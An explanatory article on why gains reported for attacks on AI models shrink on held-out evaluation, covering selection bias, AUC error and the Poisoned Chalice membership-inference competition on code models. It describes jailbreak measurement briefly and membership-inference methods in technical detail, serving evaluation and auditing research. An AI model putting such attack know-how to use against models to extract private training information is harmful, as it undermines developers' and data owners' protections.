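# Attack-benchmark gains that disappear on held-out evaluation

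## How a tuned score can overstate an attack

An attack on an AI model is an attempt to make it do something its developers tried to prevent, or to extract information they did not mean to release. Researchers design attacks to find weaknesses, and sometimes to audit a model, for instance to learn whether it was trained on a test's questions. They compare their methods on attack benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, scoring rules and target models (the models being attacked). To count as progress, a new method normally has to beat existing methods, called baselines, on the same benchmark.

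An attack's improvement on a benchmark sometimes disappears when someone else measures it. In the Poisoned Chalice competition, one team reported that its method beat the strongest baseline by about 6 percentage points at detecting whether a code file was in a model's training data (Katzy, Al-Kaswan et al., *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, 2026). The lead was gone when the organisers ran the same method against the same model on files they had withheld. This can happen without cheating, because tuning on limited data raises the score, and simple statistics show by how much.

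### Success rates and AUC

Attack benchmarks mostly use one of two scores. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the benchmark's criterion for success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how this rate is measured for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The benchmark supplies a list of such requests. The attack method rewrites each one, the target model responds, and a judge (a person, a simple text match or another model) marks the response as a success or a failure. If the judge marks 90 of 150 responses as successes, the attack success rate is 0.60.

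Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 where an older one scores 0.40. The new jailbreak did succeed more often in those attempts, but calling it better is a claim about how often each method would succeed on further requests of the same kind. The measured rates only estimate those probabilities. The two probabilities must also be defined the same way, so a rate that takes the best of several responses to each request can't be compared with one that allows a single response.

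An attack's measured success rate can be a rough estimate because benchmarks are small. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that the usual collections of harmful requests hold only 100 to 500 items, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. They calculate that with 75 successes in 150 attempts, the estimated success probability has a standard deviation of 0.041 and a 95% interval from 0.417 to 0.583.

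Membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given text or file was in a model's training data, needs a different score. The method gives each file a number, higher for files that look more like training data, and the benchmark measures how well those numbers rank the files. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen file from the training data (a member) scores above a randomly chosen file from outside it (a non-member). Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.5 and 0.3. The member scores higher in five of the six possible member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* interprets the AUC this way for medical tests, with diseased and healthy patients in place of members and non-members, and shows that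 the older Wilcoxon rank statistic estimates the same quantity.

### When a test split becomes development data

Researchers know not to test a method on the examples they fitted it to, so they set aside some of the released data. With 2,000 labelled files, they might fit on 1,500 and score on the other 500. The result is a fair estimate for files of that kind if they fix the method first and score it only once. Usually, though, they score a variant on the 500 files, change a setting, score it again, and eventually keep whichever variant did best. The 500 files have then helped to choose the method, even though no variant was fitted to them.

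*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) warns that performance measured on the data used for tuning may overestimate how well a system generalises. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) explains that even if every candidate's score is unbiased before selection, the selected candidate's score will tend to be too high. The development set therefore has to cover all data and models that a method's authors can use while designing and tuning it, including any part they set aside themselves. A score they measure on such a part is a participant-side result.

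Even data with hidden answers can belong to the development set. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes the common arrangement, in which competitors receive a training set with answers and a test set without them. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test set. The host bases the final ranking on the rest, and keeps those scores secret until the contest closes. Competitors never see the answers for the public part, but they use their scores on it to refine their entries. In a contest on detecting radioactive sources that Anderson-Cook and colleagues helped to design, sixteen teams made nearly 1,000 submissions, and the top four made between 100 and 250 each. After that many scored submissions, only the secret part can serve as a held-out evaluation, in which the organisers score a method on data or models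 that its authors could not use while developing it.

### The gain, and two places to lose it

Attacks are best compared by their gain, which is a method's score minus the strongest baseline's score on the same data and model. Beyer and colleagues ran one widely used automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changed only details of the set-up, such as the chat template and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among configurations they considered reasonable. An author who copies a baseline's score from an older paper could therefore report a gain of 14 percentage points that comes entirely from differences in set-up.

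A gain can shrink in two steps. In the invented example below, the authors developed their method on model A. The organisers then tested it on withheld data, first with model A and then with model B, which was also withheld.

| Test | New method (AUC) | Strongest baseline (AUC) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data, model A | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Held-out data, model A | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
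| Held-out data, model B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Of the original 0.08, the move to new data on the same model costs 0.03, and the move to a new model costs another 0.04. In general, if G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the gains in the three rows, the total loss is

G₁ − G₃ = (G₁ − G₂) + (G₂ − G₃).

The first term, the loss on model A when only the data change, suggests that the authors selected a lucky variant or that their method exploited a peculiarity of the released data that the withheld data lack. The second term, the loss between model A and model B, suggests that the method depends on features of the model it was tuned on. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built on the target model itself, from transfer attacks, built on another model. The second term shows how much of the advantage over the baselines transfers.

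Without the middle row, only the total loss is known. If an organiser changes the data and the model at once, a loss of 0.07 could come from either. In membership inference, the right answers also depend on the model, because a file in model A's training data may be absent from model B's. The two models can share a test set only if every file has the same membership status for both. Otherwise, the second step changes some of the data as well as the model.

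Held-out results suggest overfitting only if the new method's gain over the strongest baseline shrinks. Suppose the method's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.63 on the held-out data while the baseline's drops from 0.62 to 0.55. The gain is still 0.08, so the held-out items are simply harder, and the lower score is no evidence of overfitting. A method may also keep its 0.70 and lose its whole gain because a baseline has risen to the same level. When a test becomes very hard, every method's AUC moves towards 0.5 and the differences between methods shrink. A fall from 0.70 against 0.62 to 0.54 against 0.52 may therefore be due more to the test's difficulty than to tuning, so it helps to look at the absolute scores too.

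### The best of k variants

Selection bias is the upward error in the score of a variant that someone chose because it scored highest. In the simplest case, k variants all have the same true score μ. The measured score of variant i is μ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard error of the test. Each variant scores μ on average, but the researchers report the largest of the k scores, and its expected value is μ plus the expected largest error. The expected largest error is zero when k = 1. With more variants, it is positive unless all the errors are identical, because the researchers choose a variant after seeing the scores.

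A short proof of the upper limit appears in an appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), among other places. Here M is the largest error and δ is any positive number.

1. The exponential function is convex, so exp(δ·E[M]) is at most E[exp(δM)].
2. The exponential of the largest error is one term in the sum of the exponentials of all k errors, so it cannot exceed that sum.
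3. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the expected value of exp(δεᵢ) is exp(δ²σ²/2). The sum therefore has an expected value of k·exp(δ²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/δ + δσ²/2.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k).

So the winner's expected score exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 ln k). The proof does not require the errors to be independent. The limit rises slowly with the number of variants, from 2.4 standard errors for 20 variants to 3.3 for 250, but it is proportional to σ, which depends on the amount of data available.

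For 20 independent variants, the expected excess is about 1.87 standard errors, somewhat below the limit. An approximation in McLatchie and Vehtari's *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) gives 1.88 at one of the settings they discuss. Beyer and colleagues put the standard deviation at 0.041 for a jailbreak benchmark with 150 requests and a success rate of one half. The best of 20 equally good and independent variants would then score about 7.6 percentage points too high on that benchmark.

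To do the same for the AUC one needs its standard error, for which Hanley and McNeil supply a formula. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of members and n₀ for the number of non-members,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Medical researchers use it to plan their samples. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, expected an AUC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other, and obtained a standard error of about 0.047.

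For a membership inference method with a true AUC of 0.60, Q₁ is about 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45. With n examples in each class, the standard error is roughly 0.40/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. The table shows how this affects the best of 20 variants that all have a true AUC of exactly 0.60.

| Examples per class | Standard error | Expected excess, independent variants | Upper limit σ√(2 ln 20) | Expected excess, correlation 0.8 |
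|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

With 100 examples per class, the authors can expect to report about 0.675 if they pick the best of 20 variants of a method whose true score is 0.60. Selection alone could therefore easily produce an apparent lead of 6 points, as in the opening example, on a split of that size. With 1,000 examples per class, it would explain less than half of that lead.

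The winning variant's gain over a single fixed baseline is too high by the full excess in the variant's score, because the baseline's expected score is correct. Choosing the strongest of several baselines offsets part of this, because that choice inflates the baseline's score too. With three equally good and independent baselines, the strongest scores about 0.85 standard errors too high on average, which would leave a net bias of about one standard error in the gain of the best of 20 variants.

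The last column of the table is closer to ordinary practice than the column for independent variants, because twenty versions of one method, scored on the same files, tend to make the same mistakes. If the split contains unusually easy files, all twenty scores go up together, and picking the best variant inflates the score further only through the part of the error that differs between variants. When every pair of variants has errors with correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ), which is 0.45 at ρ = 0.8. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, states the general rule that reducing the mean-square differences between normal variables cannot raise their expected maximum. Choosing among twenty small adjustments to one threshold therefore inflates the score less than choosing among twenty different ideas.

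Selection can inflate the top score most when the variants are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) considers K models that share one validation set. It proves that differences in true quality can only lower the expected excess of the top score over the true score of the best model. If one variant is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise, so selection adds little bias. The paper also shows that the bias per observation disappears as the data grow. Its theorems apply to scores that add up item by item, such as a success rate. The AUC compares pairs, but its standard error falls in the same way.

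McLatchie and Vehtari demonstrated the effect in a simulation. They generated 100 data points, fitted a series of simple regression models to them, and chose the model with the best cross-validated score, which is an average over repeated splits of the same data. The bias was negligible with two candidates, but with 100 the winner's score was clearly too high unless the one predictor with a real effect had a coefficient above about 0.3. Even so, the chosen model was hardly worse on new data than the best available one. A team developing an attack can likewise pick a good variant and still publish a score that no one will reproduce. McLatchie and Vehtari add that the bias is likely to compound when one selection builds on another, as when a team chooses a scoring rule, then a way of preparing the files, then a threshold. So k has to count every variant whose score influenced a decision, including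 those left out of the paper.

All this shows how large selection bias can be under the stated assumptions. Finding its size on test sets that researchers have actually reused requires measurement.

### Error from the choice of models

A held-out evaluation on new data removes the selection bias, provided that the organisers score one final version of each method. Random error remains, because they too have a limited number of items. For the gain this error is often smaller than for either score alone. The method and the baseline run on the same items, so part of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) adapted the statistical comparison of two AUCs to this situation. The saving can be large. According to Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC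 AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, a study that is to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82 needs 2,807 cases per group if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.3, and 909 if the correlation is 0.8. (Their figures are for continuous scores.)

But more items only make the answer more precise for the model the organisers tested. If the claim is that an attack works on language models in general, or on code models in general, the tested model is one draw from a larger group, and the gain will differ between models in that group. Medical statistics has long dealt with a similar problem, since adding scans to a study does not show how another doctor would perform. McNeil and Hanley (1984) explain that when several doctors read the same scans, the analysis has to consider variation between readers as well as between cases.

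Suppose that a method's true gain varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the error from the limited number of test items is 0.006. These values, like the 20 variants and the AUC of 0.60 above, are invented for illustration. If the organisers use one held-out model to estimate the average gain over all models, the standard error is √(0.03² + 0.006²), or about 0.031. Unlimited test items would reduce it to 0.030. Five held-out models, each with its own items, would reduce it to about 0.014. If all five share the same items and the same item error, the figure is about 0.015, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the additional models.

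The calculation assumes that the five models are independent draws. Five checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from a single training run would probably resemble one another, and would then count as fewer than five independent draws.

The same variation makes a loss between model A and model B hard to interpret when there is only one of each. If true gains have a standard deviation of 0.03 across models, the difference between the gains on two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so the loss of 0.04 in the invented example would be ordinary even without any tuning to model A. It would be even less surprising if model A had been chosen from several models because the method did best on it. Under the same assumptions, the largest of five true gains is on average about 0.035 above the mean gain across all models, so the gain on a new, randomly chosen model would be lower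 by that much on average.

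## The Poisoned Chalice competition: one gain vanished, one held

The organisers of the Poisoned Chalice competition scored every method on withheld files with two models, one that the participants had worked on and one that they had not seen. Scores on the first model show what happened to a method's gain when only the files changed, a comparison that many evaluations lack. The organisers' report covers only two entries, too few to show how often gains disappear.

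### Files, models and rules

Katzy and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the University of Alberta held the contest alongside a software engineering conference in 2026. It concerns a problem in testing language models that write code. A model may do well on a test file by recalling it from its training data. When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test files, although this takes a lot of computing resources. The Stack v2, a collection of public code that many developers train on, exceeds 90 terabytes. When developers keep the data secret, researchers need membership inference. The Poisoned Chalice organisers planned to use the most accurate and generalisable entry to check whether The Heap, their collection of test files, overlaps with the training data of closed models.

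The organisers needed models with known training data to score the entries. The main candidates were StarCoder2, SmolLM2 and Mellum. Participants received two StarCoder2 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, for development. The organisers withheld Mellum-4B, a code-completion model from the software company JetBrains. On the Poisoned Chalice website, they said only that the hidden model would have fewer than 7 billion parameters and would run in a standard software library. *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference*, a Delft thesis on one of the baselines, also used Mellum-4B, StarCoder2-3B and a SmolLM model. With so few candidates, a team could have guessed the hidden model, but nothing suggests that either team tried.

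The members came from Stack Edu, a part of The Stack v2 that was in the training data of both StarCoder2 and Mellum. The non-members came from The Heap, which excludes exact and near duplicates of files in The Stack v2. All files were in Go, Java, Python, Ruby or Rust. The non-member labels are a little less certain for Mellum, because a file absent from The Stack v2 could have entered Mellum's training data from another source. Such errors would push every method's AUC on Mellum towards 0.5.

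Files from two different collections can differ in ways unrelated to the model, such as dates, licence texts or newly released libraries. To remove the easy cases, the organisers sampled 500,000 files, trained a simple classifier to guess each file's collection from its words, and kept only the files it got wrong. The next section examines a side effect of this filter. According to the Poisoned Chalice website, every membership inference method the organisers tried did worse on the filtered files than on a random sample.

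The organisers released two labelled splits, a training split and a test split, both of which belong to the development set. They withheld a third split for evaluation, with 5,000 files per language, or 25,000 in all. For Mellum, Katzy and colleagues describe a "corresponding held-out dataset" built on the same principles, so the files for the two models may not be identical.

Participants had white-box access, meaning they could inspect a model's weights and internal calculations as well as its output. Each team submitted a program that takes a model and a dataset as input. The Poisoned Chalice submission rules allowed each program 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The organisers ran all the programs on their own hardware, so no team measured its own final score, and they contacted teams about minor technical problems. According to the website, final scores would cover only the unseen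 model and data, but Katzy and colleagues also published scores for StarCoder2-3B on withheld files.

### The three baselines

A language model reads a file as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let pₜ be the probability it assigned to the actual token at position t. The logarithm of pₜ is zero when pₜ is 1 and becomes more negative as pₜ falls. All three baselines use these logarithms and assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in its training data than to those in other text.

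The Loss baseline averages the logarithms over the whole file:

Score = (1/T) · Σ log pₜ,

where T is the number of tokens. ("Loss" is the name for the same quantity with the sign reversed.) Suppose a file has five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.11, −0.22, −0.69 and −2.30, and the score is −0.69.

Min-K% Prob averages only the lowest-probability tokens. With K at 40, the same file scores the average of −2.30 and −0.69, or −1.50. The reasoning is that nearly any code model can predict a closing bracket, so the difficult tokens should be better evidence of whether the model has seen the file. Vasilescu, who helped write the baseline programs, points out in *The Illusion of Ability* that code is more predictable and repetitive than human speech, since programmers reuse the same idioms. A plain average therefore includes many tokens that carry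 little information about membership.

The third baseline, Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC), compares the file with copies in which tokens have been swapped at random. For each version, it measures the gap between the tokens that the model predicted confidently and those that it did not. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) gives the score as the original's gap minus the average gap of the copies. The subtraction removes the part of the score that comes from a file being easy to predict, because its altered copies should be fairly easy too. Altering the file should make more of a difference if the model has memorised it.

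The website lists a fourth baseline, SURP, but Katzy and colleagues give no final scores for it, so the gains below are measured against the strongest of the other three.

### CalibratedProbs and SERSEM

Alexander Berndt and three colleagues tested several scores that need only the output probabilities. These included the average log-probability, a score based on the slope of the token probabilities, and Min-K%++, which uses the difficult tokens, like Min-K%, but first standardises their log-probabilities. Their best method, CalibratedProbs, adjusts the average log-probability for how varied the file's tokens are. This is meant to correct for repetitive files. A file with forty nearly identical lines is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it, so its high average is weak evidence of membership. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*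 (2021) had earlier proposed the broader idea of adjusting membership scores for how difficult each example is.

Since the Loss baseline is also the average log-probability, comparing CalibratedProbs with Loss shows what the diversity adjustment adds.

The other entry, *SERSEM* (Dikici, Kara and colleagues, 2026), uses labelled data and the model's internal state. It is based on the view that memorisation shows most clearly in the parts of a file where a human programmer's choices were idiosyncratic.

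1. A program analyses the structure of the file and gives each part a weight. Brackets, operators and keywords get 0.1, ordinary names 1, and names of ten or more characters 3. Text strings and formatting errors get 5. Comments, names that fail an English dictionary check and notes such as "TODO" get 10.
2. The program transfers these weights to the tokens. For each token, it calculates how many standard deviations the model's raw score for the correct token lies from the average over the whole vocabulary. It converts the results to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies them by the weights.
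3. It also records the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. It averages them over the file twice, once with equal weights and once with the weights from step 1, and joins the two averages.
4. Using files with known membership, it trains a small neural network, called a probe, on each selected layer to separate members from non-members.
5. For a new file, it combines the outputs of the five best probes into one score.

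Dikici and colleagues expect the middle layers to be the most informative, because the last layers mostly serve to produce correct syntax. They took the probing part from LUMIA, an existing method. They say that SERSEM uses both the token scores from step 2 and the probes, but the only rule they give for calculating the final score concerns the probes.

They drew 10,000 development files per language, half of them members. They trained the probes on 5,000 files per language and measured the result on the other 5,000, so their participant-side AUC is based on 25,000 files across all languages.

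### The scores before and after

The table gives the overall AUCs. Dikici and colleagues obtained the baselines' participant-side scores by running the official baseline programs on their own 25,000 files.

| Method | Participant-side, StarCoder2-3B | Final, StarCoder2-3B | Final, Mellum-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERSEM | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| CalibratedProbs | 0.66 | 0.591 | 0.568 to 0.613 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.568 to 0.613 |
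| Loss | 0.588 | 0.594 | 0.568 to 0.613 |
| PAC | 0.471 | 0.563 | 0.568 to 0.613 |

Katzy and colleagues report the Mellum scores of the four methods other than SERSEM only as a range in the text, 0.568 to 0.613, so the gains on Mellum are also ranges.

| Test | Gain of CalibratedProbs | Gain of SERSEM |
|---|---|---|
| Development data, StarCoder2-3B | about 0.06 | 0.198 |
| Held-out data, StarCoder2-3B | −0.006 | 0.176 |
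| Held-out data, Mellum-4B | −0.045 to 0.045 | 0.140 to 0.185 |

CalibratedProbs lost its entire gain at the first step, when the files changed but the model stayed the same. Katzy and colleagues call this a generalisation gap. A change of model cannot explain the loss, because Berndt and colleagues had developed the method on the same model, StarCoder2-3B.

Harder files can't explain the lost gain either. The strongest baseline in Berndt and colleagues' comparison scored about 0.60 on the development data and 0.597 on the withheld data. In Dikici and colleagues' run, Loss and Min-K% were within 0.006 of their final values. The gain disappeared entirely because CalibratedProbs' score fell by about 0.07. It did no better than Loss on the withheld files, so the diversity adjustment added nothing there.

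CalibratedProbs's rank below Loss and Min-K% is less meaningful. If half of the 25,000 withheld files are members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is about 0.0036. A difference of 0.006 between two methods is then 1.2 standard errors if their errors are independent and about 2.6 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Katzy and colleagues give no confidence intervals. CalibratedProbs was roughly level with the two baselines, and its final score is precise enough to rule out a true AUC near 0.66.

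### Possible causes of the CalibratedProbs loss

Selection bias is an obvious possible cause, since Berndt and colleagues chose CalibratedProbs because it did best. Katzy and colleagues don't give the number of variants or files. They mention four kinds of score and say that cutting files off after 200 or 300 tokens made the results worse, so the team measured at least six configurations.

Solving the previous section's formulas for the size of the split shows how small it must have been. The table assumes that all variants have a true AUC of about 0.59 and gives the number of members (with an equal number of non-members) at which selection alone would add 0.069 to the winner's expected score.

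| Variants tried | Members needed, independent errors | Members needed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | about 10 |
| 20 | about 120 | about 25 |
| 100 | about 210 | about 40 |

The normal approximation is crude for the smallest numbers, but selection could have produced the whole lead on a split of one or two hundred files. No realistic search could have produced it on a split with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, because even at the theoretical upper limit, σ√(2 ln k), the team would have needed about three million variants.

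There was plenty of data, since Dikici and colleagues drew 50,000 files from the same release. A team might still score only a few hundred whole files at a time to save computing time, especially when comparing many ideas. If Berndt and colleagues chose their method on one part of the data and then measured it once on another, the 0.66 would have no selection bias. Bad luck would still be possible, but the fall would be within two standard errors only if the split contained no more than about 130 members. The same files would also have had to favour CalibratedProbs while barely affecting the baselines.

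The released and withheld files may differ in a way that affects only CalibratedProbs, which adjusts for token diversity. Loss and Min-K% ignore token diversity, so their performance could stay level even if the adjustment stopped helping. If members in the released files happened to have more or less diverse tokens than non-members, the adjustment could separate the two groups without detecting memorisation, and it would then fail on files without that difference. Katzy and colleagues took both splits from the same filtered pool, so a large difference between the splits is unlikely if they divided the pool at random.

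The website gives The Stack v2 as the source of the members, but the report gives Stack Edu, the subset selected for educational value. The website may have used the parent collection's name as shorthand. If the released members came from all of The Stack v2 and the withheld ones only from Stack Edu, their token diversity could well differ. The steady scores of Loss and Min-K% make such a large change less likely but don't rule it out.

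The mix of languages could also have mattered. In Dikici and colleagues' run, the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.566 on Rust to 0.637 on Ruby, so a team that tested mostly on Ruby would get higher numbers, including for the baselines. Berndt and colleagues' strongest baseline was close to the average for all five languages, which suggests that they used a similar mix.

Finally, the organisers' program may have behaved differently from the one Berndt and colleagues ran. PAC's scores show how much results can change between two runs. Using the official program on StarCoder2-3B, Dikici and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.471, while the organisers obtained 0.563. This difference of 0.092 is larger than the fall in CalibratedProbs' score, and neither group had any reason to tune PAC. Sampling error cannot explain it, because with 12,500 files per class, an AUC of 0.471 is nearly eight standard errors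 below chance. PAC tended to rank non-members above members in that run, most strongly on Ruby, where its AUC was 0.424, although Loss and Min-K% both had their best results on that language.

Dikici and colleagues note that their graphics card required the float16 number format, whereas the competition used bfloat16, which stores numbers with less precision but over a wider range. They also limited files to about 8,200 tokens. File length may matter because PAC's random swaps break the syntax of the code. Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) found in *AST-PAC* that PAC gets worse as the syntactic structure of files grows larger. None of this establishes why the two runs differ, but it does mean that a change of several points between a participant's run and the organisers' run is weak evidence of overfitting unless both ran the method the same way.

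CalibratedProbs should be less fragile than PAC, since it makes no random copies and is an adjusted version of Loss, which hardly changed between the two runs. But it relies on a measure of diversity, which usually depends on how much of the file the program reads, because long files repeat more of their tokens than short ones. In the team's tests, reading only the first 200 or 300 tokens lowered the score. If the organisers' program cut files off earlier than the team's, the AUC could fall without any overfitting.

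Running the submitted program on the released test split would narrow down the causes of the fall. If it scored about 0.66 there, the fall must have come from selection, luck or a difference between the files. A score of about 0.59 would point to the program or its settings. The Poisoned Chalice rules required each team to report results on the released test split and allowed the organisers to disqualify a program that failed to reproduce them. Katzy and colleagues don't report the result of such a check, or say whether Berndt and colleagues' 0.66 came from that split or one Berndt's team made. Anyone with the submitted program could run the check, and the rules require teams to publish their code once the organisers accept an entry.

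Katzy and colleagues' results show that the gain disappeared and at which step, but not why. Given the published numbers, selection on a small split and a difference in how the program ran are both plausible causes.

### What SERSEM kept

SERSEM's gain over Min-K% on StarCoder2-3B fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when the files changed, mostly because SERSEM's own score dropped by 0.018. Min-K%'s score also rose slightly. With 12,500 files per class in both tests, SERSEM's drop is more than four standard errors, which is too large to be random error alone. Selecting among 20 variants could inflate a score by at most about 0.007 on a test of that size. A small difference between the files or the change of number format could explain the rest of the drop, but either effect would be small compared with the remaining gain of 0.176.

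In the second step, to Mellum, SERSEM's gain shrank by at most 0.036 and may not have shrunk at all. The amount is uncertain because the other methods' scores are given as a range. If the highest score in that range, 0.613, belongs to a baseline, SERSEM's gain on Mellum is 0.140. If it belongs to CalibratedProbs, the strongest baseline may be lower and the gain larger, up to 0.185. Dikici and colleagues had also measured 0.787 on StarCoder2-7B, almost the same as on the smaller model, but Katzy and colleagues report no final score for the 7B model. Mellum is the only evidence from outside the StarCoder2 family.

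SERSEM's probes learned from 25,000 labelled files, whereas the three baselines (Loss, Min-K% and PAC) do not learn from labels. SERSEM's large gain therefore combines the benefit of training on labelled data with the benefit of its design. LUMIA, which also trains probes on activations, would have been a more informative baseline. Dikici and colleagues also report no version of SERSEM without the token weights, and ordinary probes with equal weights may well achieve most of the 0.77.

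Their results by language are inconclusive. Dikici and colleagues attribute the high AUCs on Ruby and Go to the freedom those languages give programmers to write idiosyncratic code, and the lower ones on Rust and Java to stricter structure. Go fits this explanation poorly, since its standard formatting tool imposes a uniform layout. The pattern also doesn't hold for gains. SERSEM has its highest AUC on Ruby, 0.816, but Min-K% also does best there, and SERSEM's gain of 0.18 is below its average of 0.20. The gain is largest on Go, at 0.21, and smallest on Rust, at 0.17. SERSEM outperforms the baselines by a similar amount in all five languages, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from the probes rather than the token weights.

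A probe trained on labelled files from The Stack and The Heap may also learn differences between the two collections, as well as signs of memorisation. The organisers built the withheld sets in the same way as the released ones, so any such differences would probably be present in all of them. A gain based on those differences would then persist on new files and even on a new model. The evidence that SERSEM did not overfit to one set of files therefore does not yet show that it detects membership.

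### Whether SERSEM learned from Mellum

How to interpret the score of 0.753 on Mellum depends on how the probes were trained. Dikici and colleagues may have trained them on StarCoder2 and submitted them in finished form, with the organisers then applying them to Mellum unchanged. Alternatively, the submitted program may have contained labelled files from the development set and trained new probes on Mellum's activations before scoring the withheld files.

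The published rules permit probes and any calculation on the target model, and they don't mention retraining with labelled data. Neither Katzy and colleagues nor Dikici and colleagues say whether the submission contained finished probes or a program that adapts to each new model. Dikici and colleagues published trained weights, which would fit finished probes, but they also describe the choice of the best layers as dynamic, which would fit an adaptive program.

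Retraining seems more likely. A probe learns which combinations of activations in one network go with membership, and a separately trained network is unlikely to store the same information in the same positions, even if its layers are the same size. Probes from StarCoder2 should therefore perform close to chance on Mellum. The token scores of step 2 would carry over, since they depend only on the output. But the other methods based on output probabilities reached 0.613 at most, so the token weights would have to add 0.14 on their own to reach 0.753. The submitted code would show whether the probes were retrained.

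Retraining would not have required any withheld labels. The released member files come from The Stack v2, and Katzy and colleagues state that Mellum's training data include the part of it that they used. A program could therefore use the released files to learn to recognise membership in Mellum, and then score different files. The published rules allow this, but the method would then be designed without access to Mellum and still be fitted to it. The score would show whether the same method works on a second model when labelled files for that model are available, but not whether a detector trained on StarCoder2 works on Mellum.

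The distinction matters for the organisers' plan to check The Heap against closed models. If a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders have no reliable list of members to train probes on. If the model is available only through an online service, they can't read its activations either. CalibratedProbs and the baselines need no labels, but they were only slightly better than guessing on the final data.

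Experiments on another type of model give some idea of how much the missing labels can reduce an attack's performance. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a classifier trained on labelled examples from the target model with one trained elsewhere and applied without such labels. On GitHub code, the AUC was 0.801 with the labels and 0.755 without them. On the other five kinds of text, the AUC fell by 0.004 to 0.019 without them. These classifiers used 46 summary features of each text, which should carry over between models far better than raw activations, so probes like SERSEM's could lose much more.

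An audit would also have to avoid wrongly flagging too many files, and the AUC doesn't show how well a method does this. Katzy and colleagues chose the AUC because researchers have not agreed on an acceptable false positive rate, and they add that identifying files with near certainty means keeping only a small fraction of those that score as members. In the diffusion experiments, the classifier with an AUC of 0.801 on GitHub code found 15.9% of the members when it wrongly flagged 1% of the non-members. At those rates, a method applied to 10,000 files, 1,000 of them members, would flag about 159 members and 90 non-members, so more than a third of the flagged files would be non-members.

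## Membership tests in which the data give away the answer

SERSEM's gain held on withheld files and on a withheld model, but a method can pass both tests by recognising where a file came from. Suppose all members in a test date from before 2017 and all non-members from after 2023. A method that recognises older text will rank the members higher, even if the model has retained nothing from its training data. This is called leakage, because the test data give away the answer and a method can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

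Researchers look for leakage with a blind baseline, a classifier that predicts membership from the data alone, without querying the target model. If members and non-members are random draws from one collection, its AUC should be about 0.5. If its AUC is clearly higher, part of an attack's score could also come from the data rather than the model.

### WikiMIA and its successors

The cleanest way to test for membership would be to split a collection at random, train a language model on one half, and then try to tell which half each text came from. Few researchers can afford to train a large model for this, so most take a finished model and collect the texts afterwards. They pick members from a source that developers commonly train on, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from later additions to the same source.

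WikiMIA, a dataset from 2023, is built this way. Its members are excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. Min-K% Prob, one of the Poisoned Chalice baselines, was introduced alongside WikiMIA, with a reported AUC of 0.74 on LLaMA-30B. *SoK*, a review of the field by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), counts at least ten other methods tested on WikiMIA or similarly built datasets.

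Min-K% Prob uses no dates or labelled examples, but it can still benefit from the gap in time. The training data of a model trained in 2022 include a lot about the events of 2016 and nothing about those of 2023, so the model will probably predict the older pages better even if it was never trained on them.

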